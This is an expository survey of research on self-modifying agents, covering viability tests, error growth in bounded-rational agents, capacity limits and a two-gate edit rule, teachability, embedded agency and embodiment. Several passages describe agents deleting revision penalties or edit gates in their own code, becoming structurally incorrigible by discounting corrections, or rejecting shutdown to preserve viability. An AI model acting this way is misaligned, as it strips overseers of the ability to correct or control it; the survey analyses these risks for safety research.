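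The benefit can be far larger. In another example, a hamburger holding a million joules is in one of two places, and the system has time to visit only one. Knowing where the hamburger is gains the system an extra half a million joules on average, while acquiring that one bit can take as little as about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's test suggests a way to judge changes of ontology, though they don't apply it to self-modification. The food-seeking agent could merge the three middle places into one concept and survive as well as before, but if it merged the two ends, it would sometimes walk the wrong way and starve. An experimenter could find this out by running the agent, without knowing its goal or asking it to assess itself.

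Ignoring the goal is also the test's main weakness. If the agent's job were to report exactly where the food was, merging the middle places would ruin its work without shortening its life. Kolchinsky and Wolpert argue that survival is almost always necessary for high utility. That would justify using viability to reject some revisions, but not to choose among the rest. Rejecting revisions that reduce viability would still cause trouble for a corrigible agent, which sometimes has to accept being shut down.

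High viability does not ensure that the same agent survives. Kolchinsky and Wolpert note that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so a revision that turned one into the other could pass a viability test. A revision that turned an agent into something as inert as a rock could score very well. The researcher also chooses the viability function, the agent's boundary and the timescale. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest selecting the boundary and timescale that maximise the measured value of information, but a self-modifying agent that made these choices itself could favour the revision it already wanted.

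### Deleting the cost

An agent can't change the laws of thermodynamics, but it may be able to change code that penalizes revision. Suppose an agent with an ordinary utility function finds one revision a day that would gain it 1, and its code subtracts 1.5 for every revision. If the penalty is part of the utility function, the agent values each revision at −0.5. Without the penalty, its later self would make one every day, which the present function rates as a loss. A realistic agent, in the sense of Everitt and colleagues, would therefore keep the penalty. A hedonistic agent would delete it, because it judges the future by the function it will have then.

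Suppose that the penalty sits outside the utility function, in the routine that chooses actions. The penalty then blocks a gain of 1 every day, as measured by the utility function, so even a realistic agent has reason to remove it. The program whose search routine stops after 100 iterations is in the same position. Moving the penalty into the utility function helps only if it covers every way the agent could avoid it. If the function penalises only changes to the agent's own code, the agent could build a separate successor without the penalty.

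Koch finds that generally only designers or a fixed higher criterion can change a reward function. A coded cost is secure if it is restricted in the same way, but the security comes from the restriction, whatever the size of the cost. Ortega and Braun need a similar restriction for a different reason. An agent that reasoned about its own limits would face a harder problem than an agent without limits, so they assume that their agent can't do this and simply searches until its resources run out. This assumption doesn't hold for an agent that can inspect and rewrite its own search procedure.

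Energy requirements outside an agent's code are harder to delete, but the agent can still reduce them or shift them to others. It might find faster algorithms, move to more efficient hardware or get someone else to pay for the electricity. Kolchinsky and Wolpert similarly note that information can benefit a system even if its environment or an outside agent supplied the energy to acquire it. A self-improving agent would have ordinary reasons to make its computing more efficient, and each success would also reduce the energy needed for its next revision.

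## Imperfect choices and limited data, from 2020

The theorems on goal preservation assume that an agent always makes the best available choice. In 2020, Jakub Tětek, Marek Sklenka and Tomáš Gavenčiak dropped this assumption in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* and worked out how much an agent can deteriorate if it chooses slightly badly or knows slightly too little.

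They kept the model of Everitt and colleagues, in which the most an agent can ever collect is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when the discount factor γ is 0.9. An agent can fall short in four ways:

- **Imperfect optimisation.** The agent may choose an action whose expected discounted value is up to ε below the best.
- **Misalignment.** Its utility function differs from the correct one by up to ε at any step.
- **Ignorance.** Its probabilities for the next percept are off by up to ε.
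- **Impatience.** It discounts the future more heavily than it should.

### A small error, seen from later

Suppose an agent with a margin of error ε = 0.01 and a discount factor γ = 0.9 can adopt a policy that works perfectly for 66 steps and then does nothing useful forever. At the start, the lost future is worth 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, or a little under 0.01, so the agent's margin of error allows this choice. After the 66 steps, the agent stands to lose all 10 units it could still have collected.

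The general rule follows from the discounting. A loss that amounts to δ when measured t steps from now counts as only γᵗδ today. If the agent may lose up to ε in today's terms, then γᵗδ ≤ ε, and so

δ ≤ ε/γᵗ

| Steps from the start | Largest loss, measured at that step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.08 |
| 44 | 1.03 |
| 66 | 10 (everything) |

Tětek and colleagues prove the same bound by the same argument. Their formula has t − 1 in place of t because they number the first step 1, and it is capped at 1/(1 − γ), the most utility an agent can lose. They also show that the bound is nearly exact by constructing a chain of policies in which each hands over to the next and turns bad after a set time, like the 66-step policy above.

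A single bad choice of successor is enough to cause this exponential growth, even if errors don't build on one another, because the discount factor makes distant damage look small. A more patient agent deteriorates more slowly. With γ = 0.99, the possible loss takes about 458 steps to reach 1, compared with 44 steps for γ = 0.9.

The bound is also an average over what the agent might observe. If a policy ruined the agent's whole future after one rare percept with a probability of 0.001, the expected loss would be only about 0.009. That is also within the margin, although an agent that met the percept would be ruined at once.

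If the designers care only about the discounted sum, none of this should worry them, because by that measure the agent never loses more than ε. But designers often discount the future only because planning far ahead takes too much computation, and in that case they would care about step 66 as much as step 1.

An agent that can't modify itself is safer here only if, as Tětek and colleagues assume, its choices are within ε of the best in every situation it meets. After 66 good steps, doing nothing would lose 10 units, far more than ε, so the agent keeps working. A self-modifying agent may have replaced the procedure that kept its errors small. However, a policy in this model is a complete rule for all histories, so a fixed agent could also have the policy "work for 66 steps, then stop". If its designers had checked only that its policy was nearly optimal from the start, it could fail in the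 same way.

The same theorem also implies that wherever the original policy is still within ε of the best, restoring it loses at most ε and may gain far more. This is a good reason to store a copy of the original, though the model does not include a human operator who could restore it.

### Errors in what the agent knows

For the other three imperfections, the ability to self-modify doesn't increase the worst-case loss. An agent that has slightly wrong knowledge but chooses perfectly is a perfect agent when judged by its own knowledge, so the 2016 theorem for perfect agents applies to it. Its later policies are as good as its first by that slightly wrong standard, and the error doesn't grow.

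If the agent misjudges the value of each policy by at most x, it loses at most 2x, because the best policy can look x worse than it is and the chosen one x better. The worst cases for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01 are:

| Imperfection | Bound on the loss | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | ε/γᵗ, up to 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01, growing to 10 |
| Misalignment | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 |
| Ignorance | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 |

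Impatience has no ε, since its effect depends on both the agent's discount factor and the correct one. Suppose an agent must choose between 1 unit per step for seven steps and nothing afterwards, or nothing for seven steps and 1 unit per step forever after. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the agent values the first option at 5.2 and the second at 4.8, so it takes the first. If the correct factor is 0.99, the true values are 6.8 and 93.2. The agent loses about 86 units out of a possible 100 without modifying itself, so the loss from impatience can be very large even when it doesn't grow.

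These results also do not show that ignorance is harmless to a self-modifying agent. In the model, the agent's beliefs are only about percepts, and it knows exactly which policy it is installing. A programmer would call an agent that misunderstood its own new code ignorant, but here its mistake would count as imperfect optimisation, the one kind of error that lets the loss grow. Real systems that edit complicated code probably make this mistake often.

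When an agent has several imperfections, the bounds add up, and any error in optimisation is enough for the total to grow exponentially. Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases and don't expect every such agent to do so badly. They suspect that many realistic models of error would show similar growth, but leave models with random errors to later work. They also leave open whether an agent that knew its own margin of error would be more reluctant to modify itself, though its reasoning about that margin would be subject to the same error.

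### Learnability and capacity

Even an agent that chooses well has limited evidence about its rewrites, and some rewrites make that evidence less reliable. In *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (later retitled *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*), Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) asked when an agent that keeps improving itself can still learn.

The analysis uses a standard theory of learning from examples. A hypothesis is a rule that gives an answer for every input, such as "an email is spam if it contains more than three links". A learner chooses from a class of hypotheses, typically picking the one with the fewest errors on its training examples. The goal is a low true error, which is the error rate on new examples from the same source.

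A class is learnable if, for any accuracy and confidence short of perfection, some number of examples is enough to bring the learner's true error within the required distance of the lowest error in the class, with the required confidence. The same number must work for every distribution the examples could come from. This is usually called distribution-free PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnability.

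Whether a class is learnable depends on its capacity, which Wang and colleagues measure by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible pattern of yes and no. For example, rules of the form "yes if x is greater than k" can label a single number either way, but none of them labels 3 yes and 5 no, so their capacity is 1. Rules that label a number yes where a polynomial of degree d is positive have a capacity of d + 1.

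A learner that can fit any pattern can also fit noise, so a good fit tells it little. If a class has capacity K and the learner has m examples, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the measured and true errors of all its hypotheses differ by at most about

√((K + ln(1/δ))/m)

times a constant. With that constant set to 1 for illustration, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, a capacity of 31 gives a difference of up to 0.06. A capacity of 10,000 gives a difference of 1, which says nothing about an error rate.

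### Five axes and one bound

Ordinary learning theory assumes that the hypothesis class and the learning method stay fixed. Wang and colleagues let an agent change itself along five axes, which they analyse one at a time.

| Axis | What the agent changes |
|---|---|
| Algorithmic | How it updates, on what schedule, and when it stops |
| Representational | Its hypothesis class, or how it encodes inputs |
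| Architectural | Wiring, depth, width and access to memory |
| Substrate | The kind of computer it runs on, including its memory |
| Metacognitive | How it selects and approves its own modifications |

A new architecture affects learnability only through the hypotheses it can express, so architectural changes reduce to representational ones. The metacognitive axis also affects learnability through the hypothesis class, because it determines which classes the agent will ever adopt. A better algorithm can't make a class with unlimited capacity learnable.

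Their main theorem is that learnability is preserved if and only if some finite K bounds the capacity of every class the agent could reach by following its own rule for accepting edits. When such a K exists, the formula above limits the gap between measured and true error for whichever class the agent ends up with. Otherwise, the agent can reach classes of ever greater capacity. A class of capacity k needs a number of examples at least proportional to k, so no fixed number is enough for all of them.

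The proof assumes that all the classes lie inside one larger family whose capacity is also at most K, because bounding each class separately isn't enough. If each class contains a single hypothesis, each has a capacity of zero, but an agent that can pick any of a vast number of these classes after seeing its data can fit noise as easily as if it had one enormous class.

The substrate is an exception to the rule that capacity alone determines learnability. Moving between general-purpose computers doesn't change how many examples an agent needs, but moving to a machine with a fixed, finite number of internal states can destroy learnability. For example, the rules "yes if x is greater than k", for whole numbers k, still have a capacity of 1. However many examples it sees, a machine with N states can distinguish at most N values of k, so it will fail when the correct value is not one of them.

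Any real computer has finite memory, which also makes the theorem's condition easy to meet. An agent with a gigabyte of storage can hold at most 2 to the power of 8 billion different hypotheses, so its capacity can't exceed 8 billion however often it rewrites itself. But that bound is too large to give a useful guarantee for an agent with a million examples. In practice, the guarantee's usefulness depends on how large the capacity is compared with the amount of data.

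### Why an agent would outgrow its data

Wang and colleagues describe a tension between utility and learning, in which an agent makes changes that raise its current utility but undermine its ability to learn. They prove that this can happen to an agent whose utility never falls when it fits its data better and always rises with capacity. If an edit that adds capacity and fits the current data is always available, the agent can prove that each such edit raises its utility, so it keeps accepting them and its capacity grows without limit.

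The agent in this proof gets a direct reward for capacity, so it predictably seeks more. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only the proofs of destruction use this reward. The theorem about bounded capacity applies without it, because an agent may still exceed any bound if nothing stops it from accepting larger classes.

The agent is also shortsighted. Like Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, it edits itself only when it can prove that the edit is an improvement, but it compares only its utility just before and just after the edit. The Gödel machine has to prove that a rewrite is better for the rest of its lifetime, which would include the effects of learning badly later. Learning can therefore conflict with a utility function based only on the data in hand. This is still a realistic worry because many programs choose their modifications by benchmark scores.

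### The two-gate rule

To stop this growth, Wang and colleagues propose that an agent accept an edit only if it passes two gates. The capacity gate requires the new model to belong to a family, chosen in advance, with a capacity of at most K(m), a limit that may rise with the number of training examples m. The validation gate uses separate examples that played no part in training. It requires

V(new) ≤ V(old) − (2η + τ)

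where V is the error rate on the validation examples, η is the most by which V can differ from the true error for any model in the family, and τ is a margin.

The evaluator search in the Red Queen Gödel Machine could lose up to 2η at each replacement because of errors in its estimates. The validation gate guards against such a loss by accepting an edit only if V falls by at least 2η + τ. The new model's true error is at most V(new) + η, which under this rule is at most V(old) − η − τ. Since the old model's true error is at least V(old) − η, each accepted edit lowers the true error by at least τ, as long as η is a valid bound.

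This also limits the number of edits. If the agent starts with an error rate of 40%, the best model in the family has an error rate of 20%, and τ is 2 percentage points, the agent can accept at most ten edits. It can use the same validation examples for all of them, because η covers every model in the family at once. If it uses those examples to adjust the family or the thresholds, it loses this protection and needs new examples.

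The rule rejects many real improvements. With K = 31, a confidence of 95% and a constant of 1 in the formula for η, an agent needs about 340,000 validation examples to bring η down to 0.01. Even then, it accepts only edits that lower the measured error by at least 2 percentage points plus the margin.

### The polynomial experiment

Wang and colleagues tested the rule on synthetic data, with a model that could modify itself by raising the degree of a polynomial one step at a time, up to 30. They used 150 training examples, 60 validation examples and 1,000 test examples, added noise with a label-flip rate of 35%, and ran each policy with five random seeds. One "destructive" policy accepted any increase in capacity that didn't raise the training error.

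The two-gate policy accepted a few early edits and then stopped. Its test error was lower than that of the destructive policies, which kept adding capacity and got worse on new data.

The experiment shows the expected overfitting, but it doesn't test the guarantee. Wang and colleagues set the constant in the formula for η to 0.10, which is too small for a bound that has to hold for every distribution. With a constant of 1, a capacity of 31 and 60 validation examples, η would be about 0.75. An edit would then have to lower the error rate by more than 1.5, which is impossible. It's also unclear whether the capacity gate rejected any candidates. The limit was 31, and a polynomial of degree 30 in one variable has 31 coefficients. If they measured capacity by counting coefficients, every candidate passed the gate and validation alone stopped the growth.

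A second experiment kept the class of models fixed and varied how long training continued. By another of their theorems, for a class of smooth loss functions, the expected gap between test and training loss is at most (C/m) times the sum of all the step sizes used in training, where C is a constant. An agent could therefore limit the gap by stopping when this sum reaches a budget. In the experiment, with 500 training examples and 20 seeds, the two-gate policy stopped at a budget of 2.5, while the destructive policy ran for all 50,000 iterations.

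### What a guarantee for every distribution leaves open

An agent that loses distribution-free learnability would learn badly on some distribution, but it may still learn well from its actual data. Deep neural networks routinely do well with far fewer examples than the worst-case theory requires. For a common type of network with W parameters, Wang and colleagues suggest bounding the capacity by a constant times W ln W. For a million parameters, that is about 14 million times the constant, so a designer who relied on the bound would reject many networks that work.

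They reply that a single oversized network may generalise well, but that an agent that keeps expanding its capacity accumulates risk that ordinary training can't reliably remove. This is plausible, but they don't prove it, and experiments with small polynomial models can't show whether it holds for large networks. A designer could also test each new version on fresh data to measure how well it performs on the actual distribution.

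In another respect the theory is too lenient, because it assumes that all examples are drawn independently from one unchanging source. An agent that acts in the world influences what it sees next, and a more capable version may encounter different situations from its predecessor. If it does, the validation error measured on the old situations is weak evidence of the error on the new ones.

Wang and colleagues expect a small change to the architecture and a small change to the representation to add much more capacity together than they would separately, so they want one capacity limit for the whole agent. Nobody yet has a practical way to calculate a tight limit for such combined changes.

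### Staying open to correction

Designers may need an agent to learn corrections as well as tasks. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue in their position paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, that safety tests should therefore examine more than an agent's current behavior. They call an agent teachable if, after any series of modifications that its safeguards allow, it can still absorb new information from people and apply it beyond the cases they showed it.

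Hudson's corrigible agent has no incentive to block an update. But an agent could accept every update and still change very little. Wang and colleagues call this structural incorrigibility, and describe three ways an agent could bring it about while pursuing its ordinary goal:

- It drops a concept such as consent or deception from its representation because the concept doesn't help it earn reward. Later corrections that depend on the concept then look like noise or isolated exceptions.
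- It changes its update rule so that corrections carry less weight than task rewards.
- It changes how it approves edits, and rejects those that would make it easier to correct.

The 2025 theorem supports a different argument in the paper. If an agent's capacity is very large compared with the number of corrections, it can memorise each correction as a special case and leave the rest of its behaviour unchanged. The theorem doesn't cover the loss of a concept, because learnability only compares an agent with the best hypothesis in its own class. An agent whose class had shrunk to a single hypothesis would have zero capacity and be perfectly learnable in this sense, yet no correction could change it. A limit on capacity therefore can't ensure teachability by itself. The position paper proposes adding a "learnability floor", which would reject any edit that made the agent too hard to correct.

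Wang and colleagues ran a small test on synthetic data. One learner stopped when the sum of its step sizes reached a budget, and another continued. They then gave both learners the same limited correction and measured how much it helped on similar cases that neither had seen.

| Measure | Stopped at the budget | Continued |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of step sizes | 2.40 | 5.76 |
| Accuracy on familiar data | 91.7% | 91.5% |
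| Accuracy on shifted data | 36.9% | 37.0% |
| Test loss minus training loss | 0.030 ± 0.034 | 0.058 ± 0.037 |
| Accuracy gained from the correction | 0.50 ± 0.39 points | 0.44 ± 0.33 points |

The gap between test and training loss nearly doubled while accuracy barely changed, which fits the claim that an agent can be more brittle while looking just as competent. The evidence about correction is much weaker, because the 11.8% fall in the gain is only 0.06 of a percentage point and the spread of the results is several times larger. Neither learner modified its own learning procedure. Wang and colleagues present the test as an illustration and don't claim that it applies to large systems.

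They also cite research on loss of plasticity, in which deep networks that keep training become less able to learn from new experience. This happens even without self-modification, so a developer would have reason to test for it in any system that learns for a long time. One test they suggest is to apply a fixed batch of corrections after each round of changes and measure how much the agent's behaviour changes. The test would have to include cases outside the batch to detect memorised exceptions.

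Keeping an agent teachable may make it less capable. One proposal is to reserve part of a network for future corrections and prevent ordinary training from using it. Wang and colleagues accept this loss of performance and compare it to the distance a driver leaves for braking.

The two gates and the learnability floor work only if the agent can't rewrite them. The agent may have reason to remove a gate inside its editable software, just as it could delete the penalty for revision from its own code. The position paper suggests external approval, monitors that the agent can't change, or hardware restrictions, but acknowledges that each has limits.

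## Embodied and disembodied designs, from 2023

Hardware can put a safeguard out of an agent's reach. Some researchers argue that a body would also give an agent its standard of judgement. That standard would come from the need to keep the body working, instead of from code that someone wrote and the agent could rewrite. These researchers criticize a long tradition of treating an agent as a mind that looks at the world from outside.

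### The agent outside its world

AIXI, Hutter's universal agent, is the extreme case. It considers every program that could be producing its percepts and gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a 10-bit program counts about a thousand times as much as a 20-bit one. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over the programs that fit its history.

AIXI and its environment exchange only actions and percepts. AIXI can learn that reward tends to stop after some event, but it has no hypothesis in which the event alters the procedure that chooses its actions. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents dualistic.

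AIXI can't model itself as part of the world either. It considers only environments that a computer could at least approximate, and no computer could approximate AIXI's own calculations in that way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if the environment contains a second AIXI, the true environment isn't among the first one's hypotheses. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) aim to turn such objections into theorems, mainly for a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its percepts.

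Orseau and Ring proposed an embedded alternative in 2012. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) gives their motive as AIXI's unrealistic assumptions, which include perfect memory and an inability to modify itself. In their framework, as Hibbard describes it, the environment computes the agent, and at each step it may produce a different one. The value of a history of agents π₁, …, πₜ is

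V(π₁…πₜ) = Σ ρ(πₜ₊₁ | π₁…πₜ) × [γₜ₊₁ u(π₁…πₜ₊₁) + V(π₁…πₜ₊₁)]

Here ρ is the probability that the environment produces agent πₜ₊₁ next, u is the utility function, γₜ₊₁ is the discount for that step, and the sum runs over all possible next agents. The agent receives no separate observations, because whatever it learns is a change in the agent itself.

Suppose a robot can earn 10 units by walking past a magnet that has a 30% chance of wiping its program, or 5 units by taking a detour. If its program survives, it will earn another 100. If the robot assumes that its present program will choose all its later actions, it compares 110 with 105 and walks past the magnet. By Orseau and Ring's formula, that route is worth 10 + 0.7 × 100 = 80, so the detour, worth 105, is better.

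A designer who knows ρ can use the formula to choose which agent to put into the world, but Orseau and Ring admit that people know very little about ρ. Demski and Garrabrant object that the designer still reasons from outside the world, which an embedded agent can't do.

An agent that reasons about the world from inside it faces its own difficulties. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take $5 or $10 and tries to get as much money as possible. It knows its own source code and searches for proofs about what each choice would lead to. Let P be the statement "if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get $0". If the agent finds a proof of P, it takes the $5. P is then true, because the agent gets $5 and an "if" statement about taking the $10 is true whenever the agent doesn't take it. So the agent can prove that if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem it can then prove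 P, and given enough time to search, it takes the $5. AIXI avoids this problem only because it never treats its own choice as a fact about the world.

None of this requires a body that the agent has to look after. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) models an agent as an automaton that the environment simulates as part of its own workings. The size of the agent's internal state space limits its capacity, but that limit doesn't require it to find energy or repair itself. Authors use "embodiment" in different senses. In *Lifeworld Analysis*, Agre and Horswill use it for an agent's finite resources, limited perspective and physical location, which even a program on a rented server has. The claim that a body stabilises an agent depends on a narrower sense, in which the agent must maintain its body.

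### Software and its interpreter

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) objects to judging software apart from the machine that runs it. In the paper's informal notation, f₁ is the program, f₂ is the interpreter that turns it into behaviour, and f₃ is the reality in which it pursues its goals. How well the program does depends on f₃(f₂(f₁)), so a claim about f₁ alone is incomplete without specifying f₂. Bennett calls leaving out f₂ "computational dualism", after Descartes's view that the mind is a separate substance from the body.

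AIXI gives more weight to worlds that shorter programs can describe. Program length depends on the programming language, and so on the universal machine that interprets it. The choice of machine hardly matters for pure prediction, because a different machine adds at most a constant number of errors, but it can matter a great deal once the agent acts. If the machine gives very short programs to worlds in which leaving a room leads to endless punishment, AIXI would stay in the room and never see the evidence that it was wrong. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that AIXI is the most intelligent agent only by a measure that uses the same machine as AIXI does.

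Bennett's replacement starts from the states of the environment. A fact is true in some states and false in others, and any physical machine can express only a limited vocabulary of facts. A statement is a set of facts that can be true together, and its completions are all the statements that contain it, including itself. A task consists of some inputs and their correct completions. A policy is also a statement, and it is correct if the completions it shares with the inputs are exactly the correct ones. The learner should choose the "weakest" correct policy, the one with the most completions.

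For example, suppose the vocabulary is "switch up", "switch down", "lamp on" and "lamp off", the input is "switch up", and the only correct output is "switch up, lamp on". The policies "lamp on" and "switch up, lamp on" are both correct, but the learner chooses "lamp on" because it has three completions and the longer policy has one. If the task grows to include "switch down", and the lamp should still be on, only "lamp on" remains correct.

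Bennett states that no other rule of choice learns from fewer examples, assuming that every task in the vocabulary is equally likely. But the number of completions depends on the vocabulary. If the machine can also express "lamp bright" and "lamp dim", then "lamp on" goes from three completions to nine, while "lamp off" stays at three. Bennett ties the vocabulary to a particular physical system, so a theorist can't choose it at will. But an agent that can rebuild its own hardware can change the vocabulary, and so change which policies count as weak.

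The formalism doesn't favour any goal over another. Bennett calls the choice of correct outputs arbitrary, and assumes all tasks are equally likely to keep the environment from favouring any goal. *Why Is Anything Conscious?* (2024) uses a similar formalism and defines an organism by its vocabulary, the policies it knows, a "viability task" that describes fit behaviour, and a preference ordering over tasks. The definition lists viability and preferences separately, so neither follows from the other by definition alone.

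Bennett's argument limits what a theorem about source code can establish, since the hardware may not run the program as the theorem assumes. But designers can deal with this by describing the program and its interpreter together, as Schmidhuber did with his hardware axioms. They don't need to give the agent a body to maintain.

### A drive from vulnerability

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* tries to explain why an embodied agent would prefer some outcomes to others. The argument runs as follows:

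1. The agent's sensors, policy and actuators (the parts that let it act) belong to the environment, so events in the environment can change or damage them.
2. The agent is mortal, so it can enter terminal states, from which it can't recover.
3. A physical agent drifts towards such states unless it spends energy to avoid them.
4. An agent that lasts must therefore have a homeostatic drive, which is a tendency to keep itself in working order.
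5. Over a long period, it can best satisfy this drive by keeping many possible futures open.
6. Other agents can widen or narrow those futures, so it has a reason to look after them.

In the terms used here, the first premise makes the agent embedded, and the next two make it embodied. The fourth premise holds for agents that survive, since agents without such a tendency don't last, but it doesn't follow that every agent with a body has the drive.

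The fifth step relies on empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions influence what happens next. In a world without chance, it is log₂ of the number of different states the agent can bring about. An agent that can reach four states has an empowerment of 2 bits, and one in a terminal state has none.

Because empowerment is logarithmic, an agent that judged rewrites by expected empowerment would be fairly cautious. Suppose a rewrite would double the number of states the agent can reach but might destroy it. An agent with 4 reachable states would go from 2 bits to 3, so it should accept only if the chance of destruction is below one third. An agent with 1,024 would go from 10 bits to 11, so it should accept only if the chance is below one in eleven. An agent maximising its output would accept a chance of up to one half. This supports the paper's claim that empowerment-maximising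 agents would avoid irreversible gambles, as long as they foresee the danger. This caution does not protect the agent's other goals. A rewrite that made a nursing robot care about paperclips instead of patients might leave its empowerment unchanged.

The paper also suggests that an agent should revise itself under stress, which arises when its predicted chances of survival fall and it can't quickly restore them. Stress signals that the agent's policy or its model of the world needs changing. In living organisms, severe or lasting stress often makes both easier to revise. An agent built this way would change most when it was in most danger. That may be necessary for survival, but Buteau's simulations suggest that restraint on self-modification is also weakest when an agent is desperate.

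The evidence for care is mixed. In one experiment the paper cites, two agents each had to keep their internal state within bounds to survive. Sharing a vulnerable world and observing a partner's condition were not enough to make them help. They helped only when their own drive included the partner's departures from its healthy state. In another experiment, an agent sought the widest variety of future actions and states and had no explicit goal of helping. It still gave up some freedom so that a "pet" could move around more, once its representation included the pet's states. In both experiments, the result depended on how the researchers had included the other's states in the agent's drive or representation.

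### Borrowed goals

In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2026) object that adding empowerment to an agent only replaces one human-designed objective with another. In their view, an agent whose reward comes from an engineer has norms that are "borrowed, not generated". They draw on enactivism, a school of cognitive science that treats thinking as something an organism does through its body and surroundings while keeping itself alive.

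Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish whether a system evaluates its own behaviour from whether the standard it uses is its own. This objection can conflate the two questions.

| System | Evaluates its own behaviour? | Source of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | No | Labels that people provide |
| Control system, such as a thermostat | Yes, from moment to moment | A target that people set |
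| Reinforcement learning | Yes, including delayed effects | A reward function that people specify |
| Organism, on the enactive view | Yes | Its need to maintain itself |

They add that some programs generate their own rewards, such as a reward for learning to predict their surroundings better. This makes the standard less rigid, but they don't think any such program has a standard that arises from its own organisation.

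Hamidi and Deacon ask where a standard could come from if nobody supplies it. An animal's rewards depend on bodily setpoints, such as a healthy temperature. Evolution explains the setpoints, but evolution requires organisms that already maintain and reproduce themselves. Hamidi and Deacon use thermodynamics to end this regress. Like an organism, a candle flame maintains a pattern, but it uses up the wax it depends on as fast as conditions allow. An agent has to act to preserve the conditions for its own existence.

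Hamidi and Deacon's minimal example is a hypothetical chemical system called an autogen. One process makes catalysts, which speed up the making of more catalysts, and another assembles molecules into a container. Either process alone would run until it exhausted its materials, but when they are combined, the catalysts produce the material for the container, and the container keeps the catalysts from drifting apart. If the container breaks, the reactions restart and rebuild it. Hamidi and Deacon hold that this system can succeed or fail on its own behalf because its arrangement maintains itself. They don't claim to have shown how such a process would work in a brain, and they call this minimal agency necessary for human agency but not sufficient.

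They also argue that bodily goals can have a form that no reward function captures. Suppose an animal that forages gains 10 units of food at a 2% risk of death, and one that stays at home gains nothing at no risk. If the animal's goal is to gather as much food as possible with a risk of no more than 1%, it should forage half the time. An agent that maximises expected reward can never strictly prefer this mixture, because the mixture's value lies halfway between the values of its two parts. The theorems on goal preservation assume a utility function, so the theorem of Everitt and colleagues doesn't directly cover an animal with this goal.

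The enactive argument offers a way out of Koch's evaluative lock, in which every standard needs another standard to justify it. An agent's survival doesn't depend on what it approves of, so it can't pass this test by changing its opinion of the result. But survival tests a change only after it is made, by removing agents that fail. To guide a choice beforehand, the agent needs an internal proxy for survival, such as hunger or a battery reading, and it may be able to rewrite that proxy. A robot that permanently set its battery reading to "full" would have no signal to recharge before it ran out of power.

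It is also unclear why a goal's origin should affect its stability. A realistic agent has the same reason to keep its utility function whether an engineer or evolution supplied it. Even if Hamidi and Deacon are right that such an agent lacks agency of its own, its goal would be no easier to change.

### The good regulator theorem

A body might still give an agent a stable representation of the world if keeping the body alive required an accurate model of its surroundings. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it, but their theorem proved this only for some regulators. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues used a different notion of a model to prove a version that covers every good regulator.

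The agent has a set of internal states X, and its present state determines its action. The environment has a set of states Y. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and sends the agent a sensor reading, which moves the agent to a new internal state. An observer picks a good set G, containing the combinations of agent and environment states that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set R of combinations such that:

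- R contains at least one combination;
- R lies inside G;
- once the pair is in R, it stays in R.

For each internal state x, the observer can then read off a "belief" about the environment and a "norm" for it:

ψ(x) = all y such that (x, y) is in R

φ(x) = all y such that (x, y) is in G

By the theorem, the agent is a good regulator, with these sets, exactly when three conditions hold. The beliefs must change consistently as the agent acts and receives readings, the belief in every internal state must lie within the norm, and at least one state must have a nonempty belief.

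Consider a thermostat whose heater is on or off. The room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. After each step, the thermostat switches the heater on at 19°C or below, switches it off at 21°C or above, and otherwise leaves it alone. If the good range is 19 to 21, one suitable R is

(on, 19), (on, 20), (off, 21), (off, 20)

The pair cycles through these four combinations forever. An observer can therefore treat "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21. If the heater is on, the next temperature must be 20 or 21. A reading of 21 rules out 20 and switches the heater off, which is consistent with the belief that "off" represents.

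The same theorem applies when the good set concerns the agent's own body, for example its temperature. An animal that regulates its body can therefore be interpreted as having a model of its environment. But the model may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which does its job with only one state, so the belief an observer can attribute to it never changes.

The theorem takes the agent's machinery and the good set as given, so an agent can't use it to decide which revisions to accept. If the agent's program were treated as part of its internal state, a rewrite would be an ordinary change of state and the theorem would still hold, but the observer would still have to choose the good set. If the thermostat rewired itself to keep the room between 24 and 26, it would fail by the old good set and succeed by a new one, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either.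 Virgo and colleagues stress that the norms belong to the observer as much as to the agent, and that another observer might attribute different ones.

They suggest that enactivists might make one choice more fundamental by letting G contain all the states in which the system still exists. Nobody has yet formalised this, and they describe the mathematics of a system that maintains its own organisation as a challenge beyond their paper. A formal account would also need a rule for deciding whether a heavily revised system is still the same one.

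### Why having a body is not enough

Some critics of disembodied AI think that most robots are disembodied too. In *Glamour muscles*, Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023) give the example of a phone that sends ever more urgent warnings as its battery runs down. An empty battery has no lasting consequences for the phone, which works just as well once recharged. The same is true of a robot that walks to its charger, if people designed it to restart unharmed.

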